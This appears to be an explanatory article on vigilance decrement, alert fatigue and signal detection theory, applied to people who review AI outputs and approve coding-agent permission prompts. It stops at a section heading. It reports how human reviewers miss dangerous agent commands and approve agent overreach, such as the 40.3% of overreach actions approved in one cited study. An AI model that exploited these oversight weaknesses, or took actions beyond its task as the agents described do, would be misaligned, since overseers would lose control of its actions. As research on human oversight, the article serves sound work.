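# Vigilance Decrement and Alert Fatigue as Evidence about Human Review of AI Outputs

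## What reviewers of AI output are asked to do, and how detection is measured

Vigilance decrement is the tendency of people to become worse at detecting occasional signals the longer they spend on a monitoring task. Alert fatigue is the tendency of people to become less responsive to alerts when they receive many, most of them unhelpful. Psychologists began studying the decrement in the 1940s with radar operators in mind, while most of the evidence on alert fatigue comes from hospitals and computer-security teams. Both now apply to the newer work of checking what an AI system has written or approving what it is about to do.

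One reviewer of AI output might read a queue of replies that an AI system has drafted for a company's customers, and release or hold back each one. Another might be a software developer using a coding agent, an AI system that carries out a programming task in many steps. The agent occasionally stops and shows a permission prompt, a request for the developer's approval before it runs a command or opens a file.

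Reviewers of AI output are in a similar position to the radar operators whose task Norman Mackworth simulated in laboratory experiments published from 1948. Harmful items are rare, with long runs of harmless ones between them. Feedback is also scarce. An operator who misses an echo sees the same quiet screen as if there had been no echo, and a reviewer who releases a message with the wrong refund amount moves on to the next message. People also do not seem to sense when they are doing badly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing an AI agent, participants' confidence stayed flat across tasks even though their detection of defects varied substantially.

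Unlike the radar operator, who only had to watch, the developer is also trying to finish a program. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) stress that the user pursues a goal through the agent while also judging whether each of its steps is accurate and safe. Agents also produce plans, reasoning and intermediate results faster than a person can read them.

### Three review tasks

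*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. Oversight can include taking over when the system fails. Vigilance research applies mostly to a narrower part of oversight, error detection, which means noticing that an output or action is inadequate and deciding whether to reject it. The difficulty of error detection depends partly on how items reach the reviewer, and three arrangements should be distinguished.

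In the simplest arrangement, which is also the most like the radar watch, the reviewer reads everything. The message queue works this way if no software sorts it first. The reviewer sees harmful items only as often as the AI system produces them, and has at least a chance of catching each one.

In other systems, an automatic filter screens every output and a person reviews only what it flags. The person has fewer items to review, and a larger share of them are harmful, but nobody reviews the harmful items that the filter misses. Hospital staff who receive drug warnings and analysts who receive security alerts work this way, so the research on alert fatigue applies most directly to this arrangement.

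Approving actions on request differs from other kinds of review because the agent waits for the answer, and a refusal holds up the approver's own work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) separates it from code review because an action's effects may never appear in the finished code. According to the same study, it is largely unknown whether developers who review code carefully also look closely at the actions.

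People asked to approve an AI agent's actions often get little information to judge them by. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed approval prompt designs and found that most of those in production use show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. The same paper describes users who switch prompts off altogether because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds in a session.

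Products can combine automatic filtering with human approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which software tries to classify whether a command is safe before asking the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* defends making this mode the default by citing a company experiment in which 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands.

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, name post-hoc auditing, real-time monitoring and steering as the key practices in overseeing agents. These categories do not match the division above, because an auditor and a live monitor may each read everything or only what a filter selects.

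### Hits, misses and overrides

In this section, a signal is a harmful item. Stopping a signal is a hit, letting one through is a miss, and stopping a harmless item is a false alarm. The hit rate H is the share of signals that the reviewer stops, and the miss rate is 1 − H. The false alarm rate F is the share of harmless items that the reviewer stops. Prevalence, p, is the share of all items that are harmful.

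The same terms describe a filter or any other source of alerts. For the person who receives alerts, the most telling quantity is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are true:

PPV = p·H / (p·H + (1 − p)·F)

Suppose a filter screens 10,000 messages, of which 1% are harmful, with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%. It flags 80 of the 100 harmful messages and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Its positive predictive value (PPV) is 80 / 575, or about 14%, so roughly six in seven alerts are false even though the filter flags only 5% of harmless messages. If only 0.1% of messages were harmful, the same filter would have a PPV of 1.6%.

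The filter's PPV is also the prevalence of harmful messages in the flagged pile that the human reviewer sees, here 14% instead of 1%. This makes harmful messages less rare for the reviewer, who never sees the ones the filter misses. If the reviewer catches 80% of the harmful messages in the pile, the filter and reviewer together stop 64 of the original 100. The filter missed 20 of the 36 that escape, and the reviewer missed the other 16.

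Prevalence also limits how well a test's results apply to ordinary work. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which players approved or denied an agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats. At that prevalence, an alert source with the hit and false alarm rates above would have a PPV of 89%, and players of such a game have good reason to expect threats. The game's author also cautions that such threats have so far been rare in daily work.

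Research on alerts usually reports another figure, the override rate, which is the share of alerts that the recipient dismisses. It is easy to read as a miss rate, and it is not one. Take 1,000 alerts of which 50 are true, and a recipient who dismisses 950. The override rate is 95%. If the 50 alerts acted on were the true ones, the recipient missed nothing. If they were all false, the recipient missed every real problem. The override rate alone cannot distinguish these cases, or any case between them. (The verb has a second use that can confuse: in the framework of Gaube and colleagues, a person overrides the AI by rejecting its output, whereas a doctor overrides an alert by ignoring its warning.)

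Approving a permission prompt is the equivalent of dismissing an alert. A high approval rate may mean that users have stopped reading the prompts, or that agents mostly ask to do reasonable things. Counting misses requires knowing which requests should have been refused. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) meets this condition because it classed actions beforehand as required by the task or as overreach. Participants in its human-in-the-loop group approved 96 of the 238 overreach actions that they were prompted about. This 40.3% is a true miss rate for the prompts, but it excludes any action that the agent took without asking.

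In a live workplace, nobody has such labels for every output. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors, which they call canaries, in an agent's output and recording whether the reviewer catches them. This method measures how often reviewers miss errors, provided the planted errors resemble real ones and reviewers cannot tell when they are being tested.

### Sensitivity and criterion

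A reviewer's hit rate may fall because they have become worse at telling harmful items from harmless ones, or because they have become more reluctant to stop anything. Signal detection theory measures these two changes separately.

Signal detection theory assumes that each item produces some amount of evidence in the observer's mind. For a radar operator this might be the apparent brightness of a spot, and for a reader of messages the feeling that something is off. Harmless and harmful items both vary in how suspicious they seem. Their levels of suspicion form two bell curves, with the harmful curve further to the right. The curves overlap because some harmless messages look odd and some harmful ones look ordinary. The observer sets a cut-off, called the criterion, and reports every item that seems more suspicious than that. The hit rate is the share of harmful items beyond the criterion,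 and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless items beyond it.

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, illustrate this with curves whose means are two standard deviations apart. If the harmless mean is 0, the harmful mean is 2 and the criterion is 0.5, the observer catches 93% of harmful items and raises a false alarm on 31% of harmless ones. Raising the criterion lowers both rates. The hit rate can rise while the false alarm rate falls only if the curves overlap less.

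Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. The criterion measure c is the distance from the cut-off to the point where the curves cross. Positive values of c mean a strict observer, who demands more evidence before reporting. Both follow from the two rates:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.05) is −1.64.

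Now let the message reviewer's hit rate fall from 80% to 65% in the course of a shift, while false alarms fall from 5% to 2%. Sensitivity barely moves, from 2.49 to 2.44. The criterion rises from 0.40 to 0.83. The reviewer sees as well as before and reports less. With other false alarm rates, nearly the same loss of hits would call for a different diagnosis:

| Reviewer's state | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
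|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of shift | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| Later, with a stricter criterion | 65% | 2% | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| Later, with lower sensitivity | 65% | 12% | 1.56 | 0.39 |
| Later, with lapses on one item in five | 64% | 4% | 2.11 | 0.70 |

The last row represents a reviewer who judges as well as before when paying attention, but who is inattentive on every fifth item and does not respond to it. These lapses reduce hits and false alarms by the same proportion. In the formulas, they look like a mixture of lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion, although neither has changed when the reviewer is paying attention. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review, warns against confusing lapses with these changes.

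The remedy depends on why a reviewer misses errors. A reviewer whose criterion for flagging errors has become too strict may respond to instructions or to a change in the penalty for false alarms. Stanislaw and Todorov recall that once radiologists understood that differing criteria explained part of their disagreements, they were told to examine all images with a lenient criterion and then re-examine the positives with a strict one. These instructions would not help an observer who cannot tell normal images from abnormal ones.

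A stricter criterion may even suit the reviewer's task. In a stream of 10,000 messages, 1% of them harmful, the shift in the example prevents 297 needless interventions but lets 15 more harmful messages through. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm those 15 messages cause.

A hit rate alone doesn't show this trade-off. In the scalex.dev game, 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Some of the others caught every threat by blocking nearly every command.

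Signal detection theory applies to AI output as well as to faint lights and tones. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people looking for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs, and *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* uses it in two online experiments on people who validate information that an AI system has extracted. Sensitivity in AI review depends heavily on what the reviewer can see. If a prompt shows only a script's name, a malicious script and an honest one look identical, so the two curves coincide and d′ is close to zero however alert the reviewer is. Some participants in *Looks Fine to Me* tested the agent's code, but none of their tests could reveal the error hidden in it, so more effort of the same sort would not have helped them.

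d′ is a pure measure of sensitivity only if the two curves are normal and have equal spread, which simple yes-or-no decisions offer no way to check. If the assumption fails, d′ can change when only the criterion has moved. Rates of 0 or 1 also give infinite z values, so researchers often add 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the numbers of harmful and harmless items. This matters when signals are rare. In a test with 5 harmful items and 200 harmless ones, a reviewer who raises no false alarms has a corrected d′ of 4.19 if they catch all five harmful items and 3.48 if they miss one. That single item changes d′ far more than the whole shift did in the stricter reviewer's case.

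### Three causes of a missed item

The developer may miss a harmful command because of time on task, which is how long, or for how many items, they have been reviewing without a break. They may also miss it because such commands are rare. This prevalence effect, a rise in the miss rate when targets are scarce, can appear in the first minutes of work. Or the developer may have learned from many false alerts that prompts seldom indicate a real problem, and so approve without reading. For permission prompts, this last pattern is called approval fatigue.

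Long sessions, rare harmful items and frequent false alerts tend to occur together. A developer in the third hour of a session may have seen no dangerous command all week and may have approved two hundred prompts that proved harmless. If the developer then misses a dangerous command, any of the three could be the cause. To isolate time on task, a researcher has to compare early and late items at the same prevalence. Isolating rarity requires comparing streams with different shares of harmful items after equal time at work, and isolating the effect of false alerts requires comparing people who receive the same warning after different histories of true and false ones.

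## Radar watches and the clock test, 1943–1961

Systematic research on vigilance began with the military question of how long one man should watch a radar screen. During the Second World War, British aircraft flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay searching for German submarines. An operator on board watched a radar screen for the spot of light a submarine would produce. According to the Signals Museum, two Wellington bombers left Chivenor on 1 March 1943 for the first such patrol with a new radar set, the ASV Mark III. The set picked up its first submarine on 17 March, at a range of nine miles.

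In the same year, Kenneth Craik and Norman Mackworth wrote an unpublished note on the best length for a watch on the Mark III. They wrote it for Coastal Command, the part of the Royal Air Force (RAF) that flew these patrols. In the United States, I. H. Anderson reported in 1944 on how the length and repetition of operating periods affected radar operators' efficiency.

*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter from the US National Academies, traces the research to airborne observers who missed more signals as their watch went on, despite being well trained and motivated. The RAF asked for a study. Broadbent, in *Perception and Communication* (1958), adds that after Mackworth found a decline in his experiments, the RAF's records of submarine detections showed a similar rapid drop with time since the start of the watch. These records are weaker evidence than the experiments because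 nobody knew how many submarines the operators had missed. Fewer detections late in a watch mean a lower hit rate only if submarines were as common then as earlier.

### The clock test

In the laboratory, Mackworth could control when each signal came. His clock test imitated the radar operator's task with a pointer instead of a screen. Shalev (2022), in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes a six-inch pointer that moved in a circle over a plain white surface, jumping the same distance every second. Occasionally it jumped twice as far, and the watcher had to press a key. The watcher sat alone, as a radar operator would, and the standard watch lasted two hours.

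Accounts differ on how often the double jumps occurred. Shalev gives 12 in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour. Both could be right if Mackworth put each half-hour's double jumps into 20 minutes and left the other ten empty, which would fit Broadbent's remark that some intervals were much longer than others. At 12 per half-hour, 48 of the 7,200 movements in a two-hour watch were double jumps, a prevalence of 0.67%. Prevalence was the same in every half-hour, so a fall in the hit rate from one half-hour to the next reflects time on task.

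Watchers did much better in the first half-hour than in any later one. Mackworth found the same pattern with a simulated radar screen and with a listening test, in which people heard regular tones and reported the rare longer ones.

Secondary sources disagree about the size and shape of the decline. *Vigilance and Target Detection* puts the loss at about 10% after 30 minutes, followed by a more gradual decline, whereas Shalev describes a drastic fall after which performance stayed low. Both descriptions may fit the same data. *The vigilance decrement* reproduces three curves from different laboratories, all for tasks with about 30 signals an hour. In one, detections fall from about 85% to about 75%. The watcher detects roughly one-eighth fewer signals but misses two-thirds more, because the miss rate rises from about 15% to about 25%. The other two curves start at about 67% and 72% and end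 slightly above 50%.

Comparing whole half-hours can also hide part of the decline. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites a 1974 review by Teichner, which found that performance on many vigilance tasks reached its low point after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of the decline in the first 15. The average for the first half-hour therefore includes much of the decline.

### Breaks, calls and feedback

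Mackworth also tested ways to prevent the decline, which he reported in his 1948 paper and his monograph *Researches on the measurement of human performance* (1950). People who worked for half an hour and then rested for half an hour recovered fully when they returned to the clock. Two men who alternated half-hours kept performance roughly constant, an arrangement similar to rotating the people who review AI output.

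Much shorter breaks can help too. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment by Jenkins in which people watched for double jumps on a Mackworth clock while also pressing a button whenever a light flashed. Those who worked without breaks detected fewer jumps and responded more slowly to the light as the session went on. Taking a 30-second break every five minutes markedly reduced both effects.

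After an hour, the experimenter telephoned the watcher and asked him to do even better for the rest of the test. Performance returned to its starting level, then declined over the next half-hour. Shalev notes that having to wait for a call also lowered performance overall.

Warning watchers in advance to be especially attentive did not help. In one condition, they also monitored a display of an aircraft that supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. They were told to be on high alert at that point and to expect more signals, but their performance declined as usual. The telephone message also asked for more effort, so its effect may have come more from the interruption than from the words.

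Feedback prevented the decline for the whole two hours on both the clock and the listening test. After each signal, a loudspeaker told the watcher "Yes, that's right" or "You missed one there". Reviewers of AI output could get such feedback on planted errors, but not on real errors that nobody has found.

Benzedrine, an amphetamine, also prevented performance from declining during the watch, while dummy tablets had no effect. In 1950 the psychologist D. C. Fraser used the clock test to study the angle of the display. He did not find the usual decline and suspected that his own presence in the room was the reason. In 1953 he tested this with a different task and found that people performed much better with an experimenter present than without one.

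In 1956, Whittenburg, Ross and Andrews had watchers press one key for every ordinary jump and another for every double jump. The watchers' performance declined just as it had when people watched passively. This result counts against the idea that making reviewers click on every item will by itself keep them alert.

### Tasks that produced no decline

By the late 1950s, researchers had also found long, monotonous watches on which performance did not fall. Broadbent's comparison of these tasks suggests that the decline depends heavily on how hard the signal is to see and how long it stays visible. On Mackworth's simulated radar, performance fell sharply when the echoes were dim but only a little when they were bright. On the clock test, people who made many mistakes at the start soon got worse, while those who made few declined little.

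Fraser directly tested the effect of how long a signal stays visible. His watchers looked at a series of projected circles and reported the occasional one of unusual size. Detections fell as the watch went on when each circle stayed visible for one second, but not when it stayed for more than two seconds.

| Task | How long the signal lasted | Decline during the watch |
|---|---|---|
| Mackworth's clock | Less than 1 second | Yes |
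| Fraser's circles, brief | 1 second | Yes |
| Fraser's circles, longer | More than 2 seconds | No |
| Mackworth's radar, dim echoes | 4 seconds, in one of several places | Yes |
| Broadbent's twenty dials | Until the watcher responded | No |

The radar watcher had to search a wide area and could look at any one place for only part of the time, which may explain why the radar result looks like an exception. Adams's 1956 study is harder to reconcile with Fraser's results. Adams varied the brightness and duration of signals and found no statistically significant effect on the decline. Broadbent suggests that large differences between individuals hid the effect, because Adams tested each condition on a different group.

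AI output often stays on the screen until the reviewer acts, so it is more like the dials than the clock. But a dial-watcher who missed a dangerous reading could still notice it a minute later, while a reviewer who approves a harmful message sends it and can no longer reconsider.

Performance can be poor even when it does not decline during a session. In Elliott's listening experiments, people's ability to detect sounds did not deteriorate, but throughout the session the sounds had to be far louder than they would for someone expecting a signal. In 1956, Baker used a simulated radar screen and measured watchers' restlessness with electrical contacts under their chairs. When signals came fairly evenly, about every two minutes, watchers missed no more as time passed but became more restless. When he used the uneven intervals of the clock test, detections fell much as they had in that test.

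### Inhibition and expectancy

Mackworth drew his explanation from research on animal learning. A dog that has learned to salivate when a lamp flashes will gradually stop if the flashes continue without food. Psychologists call this extinction, and some attributed it to a build-up of inhibition, a state that suppresses the response. Like the dog, the clock-watcher responded to occasional signals and received no reward. On this view, feedback acted like continued feeding, and the telephone call like a sudden disturbance that briefly restores an extinguished response.

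Experiments found that performance fell more slowly when signals were more frequent, the opposite of what should happen if watching extinguished the response to the signal itself. Inhibition can still explain the decline if people stop responding to the ordinary jumps, which they see every second, and this loss of response spreads to the similar-looking double jumps. An unpublished experiment by Wilkinson gave some support to this version. People watched for a flash of light, either with a regular buzz that always came just before the flash or without the buzz. They detected the same number of flashes on average in both conditions, but with the buzz they started better and ended worse, as if the repeated sound had added something to inhibit. However, performance also declined on some radar tasks that had no obvious repeated stimulus.

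James Deese argued in 1955 that inhibition was an unnecessary complication. Performance in his own experiments sometimes rose or fluctuated, which a theory of growing inhibition cannot easily explain. He proposed instead that an observer's readiness to respond depends on how likely they think a signal is, judging from how often signals have come so far. Someone who starts a watch expecting many signals but meets very few will expect fewer as time passes, and so will detect fewer.

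The evidence that expectancy affected detection was good. Deese, Bowen and Jenkins all found that people detected a larger share of signals when signals came more often. Watchers on the clock test also often missed a double jump that came very soon after another, perhaps because such pairs were rare. Baker's results with uneven intervals also support an effect of expectancy. The failed danger-zone warning need not contradict Deese, because he attributed expectancy to the signals people had experienced, not to what they were told.

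Expectancy is less convincing as an explanation of the decline. When Mackworth and Bakan retested people a few days later, performance fell again during the second session. Expectancy can explain this only if expectations return to a high level between sessions. Yet Elliott found that frequent signals in one session improved performance in another, which expectancy can explain only if expectations carry over. Broadbent also points to Coastal Command's radar operators, whose performance declined within a watch even though they knew that contacts were rare. He concludes that expectancy accounts well for a low average level of detection but less well for a downward trend. The low average resembles the prevalence effect.

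Two other explanations concerned alertness and attention. The first, the activation account, held that the brain needs varied stimulation to work efficiently and slows down in monotonous surroundings. Experiments in Montreal supported this under extreme conditions. People who lay isolated in a small room, wearing goggles and gloves that reduced sensation, did worse on a range of tests. But the two-key clock-watchers had extra stimulation from pressing a key every second, and it had not helped them. The activation account also doesn't explain why performance declined on the clock but not on the dials.

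Broadbent himself thought that attention wanders. After a long time on one source of information, a person briefly takes in something else, such as a faint sound, an uncomfortable chair or a daydream. These lapses last a second or so and become more frequent as the task continues. The person misses a double jump that falls within a lapse, but can still see a dial that stays in the danger zone when attention returns. Broadbent drew on experiments by Bills in 1931, in which people named a long series of colours. Very slow responses became more frequent as they continued, though average speed did not necessarily change. Lapses explain why brief signals are affected most, but they do not predict how well someone will perform between lapses. Broadbent thought each of the four accounts might be partly true.

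### Uncounted false reports

Most of these studies counted detections and paid little attention to false alarms. In 1961, at a symposium on vigilance funded by the US Office of Naval Research, Broadbent explained his own neglect of them by an implicit belief in the "guessing correction". This assumes that an observer either detects a signal or guesses, and that false alarms reveal how often they guess. With H for the hit rate and F for the false alarm rate, the usual formula for the true detection rate is:

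(H − F) / (1 − F)

The correction can make greater caution look like worse detection. For the message reviewer whose criterion became stricter during the shift, the corrected estimate of true detections fell from 79% to 64%, although sensitivity barely changed.

Jenkins was an exception because he recorded false reports. On average, people in his 1958 experiment were most likely to detect double jumps and least likely to make false reports when they were responding quickly to the light, which suggests that their sensitivity was better at those times. But Broadbent brought results to the symposium from some of Colquhoun's studies, and from similar work by the Royal Navy, in which false reports rose and fell with detections. This led him to suspect that the decline came from a stricter criterion.

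## What declines during a watch: the dispute from 1961 to 2022

To test Broadbent's suspicion that the criterion becomes stricter during a watch, researchers had to count false alarms as well as detections. Two papers from 1963 reported both counts and reached opposite conclusions.

### Opposite results

Broadbent and Margaret Gregory studied how noise and time on task affected people who watched for lights or listened for sounds. They concluded that the criterion became stricter with time while sensitivity held steady. *The vigilance decrement* notes that detections in this experiment did not fall during the watch, so there was no decline for the stricter criterion to explain.

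Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor had people watch a continuously moving clock hand for signals, which were brief pauses in its movement. Sensitivity fell as the watch went on, even when the watchers knew how the signals were distributed. It also fell in a forced-choice version, where reluctance to report cannot lower the score because people know that a signal has occurred and only have to say where or when.

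Broadbent and Gregory ran another experiment in 1965. A light flashed every 3.5 seconds, and the signal was a slightly brighter flash, which came between one and about three and a half times a minute. After every flash, people said whether it was a signal and whether they were sure. Sensitivity again did not fall. Broadbent and Gregory suggested that it falls only when a task requires difficult sensory adjustments, but *The vigilance decrement* describes this explanation as unlikely. Mackworth and Taylor had found the fall in both easy and hard versions of their task, with d′ ranging from 3.0 down to 1.0, and Broadbent and Gregory's tasks were in the middle of that range.

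Pace mattered more. In 1965 Jane Mackworth found that sensitivity to brighter flashes fell when the ordinary flashes came quickly but not when they came slowly. In 1968 she found that sensitivity fell on her continuous clock but not on Norman Mackworth's jumping pointer. The decline he had found with that pointer, the most famous in the field, may therefore have had little to do with lost sensitivity.

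In a 1969 experiment, Alan Baddeley and W. P. Colquhoun varied how common the signals were. A row of six disks appeared every two seconds, and one disk was slightly too large in 2% to 36% of the rows, depending on the condition. Hits and false alarms both tended to fall over time, while d′ did not change. The criterion became stricter, most of all where signals were rare.

John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, reviewed the evidence in 1970 and again in 1977, when he added about 30 studies, half of them industrial. He concluded that a stricter criterion almost always explained part of the fall in detections and often explained all of it. Significant losses of sensitivity were uncommon and, when they occurred, amounted to about 20% of d′. If c stayed the same, a loss of that size would lower the hit rate of the message reviewer with a d′ of 2.49 from 80% to 72% and raise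 the false alarm rate from 5% to 8%.

Harry Jerison and Ronald Pickett had raised a third possibility in 1963, that observers were sometimes not attending to the display at all. For decades, researchers studied these lapses less than the other two changes, partly because their standard measures could not distinguish lapses from a mixture of those two.

### Pace and memory

Raja Parasuraman and D. R. Davies looked for the conditions under which sensitivity falls. In 1977 they classified vigilance tasks by the sense involved, the number of sources to watch, the pace of events and the kind of comparison required. The last criterion separates simultaneous tasks, in which the item contains everything needed for the judgement, from successive tasks, in which the observer must compare the item with a standard held in memory. A reviewer does a simultaneous task when checking an AI summary against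 the source document beside it, and a successive task when checking replies against a memorised refund policy.

In previously published studies, sensitivity had fallen only in tasks that were both fast and successive. Parasuraman tested this in 1979 with four groups of listeners, who heard either 15 or 30 sounds a minute in three 15-minute blocks. In the simultaneous task, each sound was a burst of noise, and the target was a burst containing a tone. In the successive task, each sound was a tone, and the target was a slightly louder one. About one sound in 15 was a target at either pace. Listeners rated their confidence after every sound, so Parasuraman could estimate sensitivity from several levels of caution.

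Hits and false alarms fell in all four groups, as would happen if everyone adopted a stricter criterion. Sensitivity fell only in the group that listened for louder tones at 30 sounds a minute. In a second experiment, which used flashing lights, sensitivity again fell only in the successive task, where both lights dimmed together and the watcher had to remember their usual brightness.

*The vigilance decrement* suggests that the reason may be habituation, the weakening of the brain's response to a repeated stimulus, rather than memory. A slightly louder tone is almost the same as the tones before it, so habituation to those tones could also weaken the response to the target. A tone inside noise differs more from what the listener has been hearing, so habituation might weaken the response to it less.

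The evidence that pace itself affects performance is stronger. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites three studies, including Parasuraman's, in which people performed worse at a fast pace even though signals made up the same share of events. Keeping that share constant matters because faster events usually make signals a smaller share of the total, which could be mistaken for an effect of speed. Irregular timing also made performance worse, perhaps because people could no longer rest briefly between events.

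Judi See and her colleagues revisited the question in 1995 with a meta-analysis, which statistically combined results from 138 conditions in 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. For each condition, they divided the fall in sensitivity from the first to the last period by a measure of the random variation in the data. Sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions. The mean effect was 0.73 and the median 0.55, but these figures are not losses in d′ units and cannot be converted directly into missed signals.

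See and her colleagues concluded that sensitivity falls in many more situations than fast, successive tasks. They also separated sensory tasks, which depend on a physical feature such as brightness, from cognitive ones, which use letters, digits or other symbols. Pace had different effects in different combinations:

| Task | Predicted loss of sensitivity as pace rises from 5 to 60 events a minute |
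|---|---|
| Successive, sensory | Rises from near zero to about 1.0 |
| Simultaneous, cognitive | Rises from near zero to about 0.5 |
| Simultaneous, sensory | Falls modestly |
| Successive, cognitive | Falls modestly |

Reviewing text is a cognitive task, usually done at a slow pace. These results suggest that a slow pace should protect against decline when a reviewer has the source document in view, but not when the reviewer works from a memorised rule. Both predictions extrapolate beyond the data, though, because the "cognitive" tasks included spotting a zero in a series of blurred digits.

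### The false alarm floor

In 2016 David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek challenged the evidence for lost sensitivity in modern vigilance tasks. Many of these tasks are so short or so easy that people make almost no false alarms. When the criterion becomes stricter, hits fall, but false alarms are already too close to zero to fall much further. The usual formulas then give a lower value for sensitivity even though sensitivity has not declined.

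Suppose a reviewer with a true d′ of 4 sees 200 harmless and 20 harmful messages early in a shift and the same numbers later. Only the criterion changes. The reviewer would be expected to make 0.27 false alarms early on and 0.03 later, so the likeliest count is zero both times. With the usual correction for rates of 0 or 1, the calculation gives these results:

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages stopped | 17 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
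| Harmless messages stopped | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| True d′ | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Calculated d′ | 3.78 | 3.17 |
| True c | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| Calculated c | 0.92 | 1.22 |

Thomson and his colleagues ran an online experiment to demonstrate the problem. For 12 minutes, people watched a series of words and responded to the names of four-legged animals. For one group, the non-targets were all names of everyday objects. The other group also saw lures, which were names of animals without four legs. The lures appeared as often as the targets and drew more false alarms. When the researchers included all the words in their calculations, sensitivity fell and the criterion became stricter in both groups. When they compared targets with lures alone, the criterion still became stricter but sensitivity no longer fell.

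Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, accepted that very low false alarm rates are a limitation of the method, but replied that they also distort the measure of the criterion, so they are not a reason to doubt only the measure of sensitivity. The figures above support this, since the calculation gives only half of the true change in c.

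They also objected to the analysis of the lures. Signal detection theory normally compares two categories, but the experiment had three: ordinary words, lures and targets. This allows two criteria and three measures of sensitivity, so the result for lures and targets doesn't show what happened to the other two. They objected to the setting too, because people did a short word task wherever they liked, while most evidence for lost sensitivity came from sensory tasks.

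The lure experiment shows that a stricter criterion can look like a loss of sensitivity, but not how often this happened in the 138 conditions that See and her colleagues analysed. The critique also does not refute Mackworth and Taylor's result, because most of their conditions produced plenty of false alarms and the forced-choice version made the criterion irrelevant.

Other evidence supports Thomson more directly. *The vigilance decrement* describes a large study by Fernando Luna and colleagues (2021) in which measured sensitivity fell only among people whose false alarm rate started close to zero. In the same year, Jason McCarley and colleagues used simulations to test A′, a measure that many researchers had preferred to d′ because it seemed to need fewer assumptions. A′ fell whenever the criterion moved away from neutral in either direction, even though the simulated observer's sensitivity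 stayed the same.

### Separating lapses from lost sensitivity

A test with one kind of signal and one kind of non-signal yields only a hit rate and a false alarm rate, which are not enough to separate changes in sensitivity, criterion and lapses. McCarley and Yusuke Yamani therefore varied the strength of the signal from item to item and plotted how often people said "yes" at each strength. This plot is called a psychometric curve and is usually S-shaped.

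A stricter criterion moves the curve sideways, because people need a stronger signal before they say yes. Lower sensitivity makes the curve less steep. Lapses lower its top, because people who aren't paying attention miss even the most obvious signals. Guessing during lapses raises its bottom.

In *Hierarchical Bayesian Psychometric Curves Reveal Mechanisms of The Vigilance Decrement*, McCarley and Yamani had people judge the gap between two dots for 20 minutes and compared the first four minutes with the last four. They published the full results in 2021 as *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*. Among 99 young adults, the criterion became stricter, sensitivity fell and lapses became more frequent.

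Rafael Román-Caballero and colleagues replied in 2022 with *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, which applied the method to existing data from 553 people. In the test, participants usually reported the direction of an arrow but had to press a different key if it appeared slightly above or below its normal position. An earlier analysis of the data had found a clear fall in sensitivity. The new analysis, using psychometric curves, found no evidence for that fall and instead found that lapses became more frequent. The criterion also changed.

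Román-Caballero and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the need to remember a standard. People in McCarley and Yamani's task had to remember the critical gap between the dots, and their memory of it may have become less accurate even if their eyesight did not change. This explanation revives Parasuraman's distinction between successive and simultaneous tasks and applies it to an experiment designed to avoid the false alarm problem.

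McCarley's own group has since found less evidence of lost sensitivity. In *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, Gyles, Yusuke and McCarley (2021) used an online version of the dots task. They reported decisive evidence of more lapses and strong evidence of a stricter criterion, but only "anecdotal" evidence, meaning too weak to rely on, of lower sensitivity. In a replication, *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023) attributed most of the decline to the criterion and lapses. They registered their plan in advance, which limited their freedom to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

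All these tasks involved small visual differences. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley instead asked people to interpret numbers while imagining they were cybersecurity officers. Four three-digit readings of network activity appeared every 1.5 seconds, and participants judged each set by its average. Readings averaged 490 for normal activity and 510 for malicious activity, but varied so much that a single reading was unreliable. One set in five was malicious. After a short practice, participants did the task for 12 minutes.

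Between the first and last four minutes, the hit rate fell by about one percentage point and false alarms by slightly less. Neither change was clearly different from zero. The researchers' model estimated that lapses rose from 5% to 7% of trials, while people became somewhat better at estimating the average. The two changes partly cancelled out. The criterion did not become stricter. (A lapse in this model is a response that doesn't depend on the numbers, so it includes pressing the key at random.)

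This is encouraging for people who review symbols and text, but 12 minutes is short and 20% is a high prevalence. The researchers excluded 20 of the 200 participants because their sensitivity was too low in at least one block. That rule removes people who misunderstood the task, but it could also remove those whose sensitivity fell most.

### Why performance might decline

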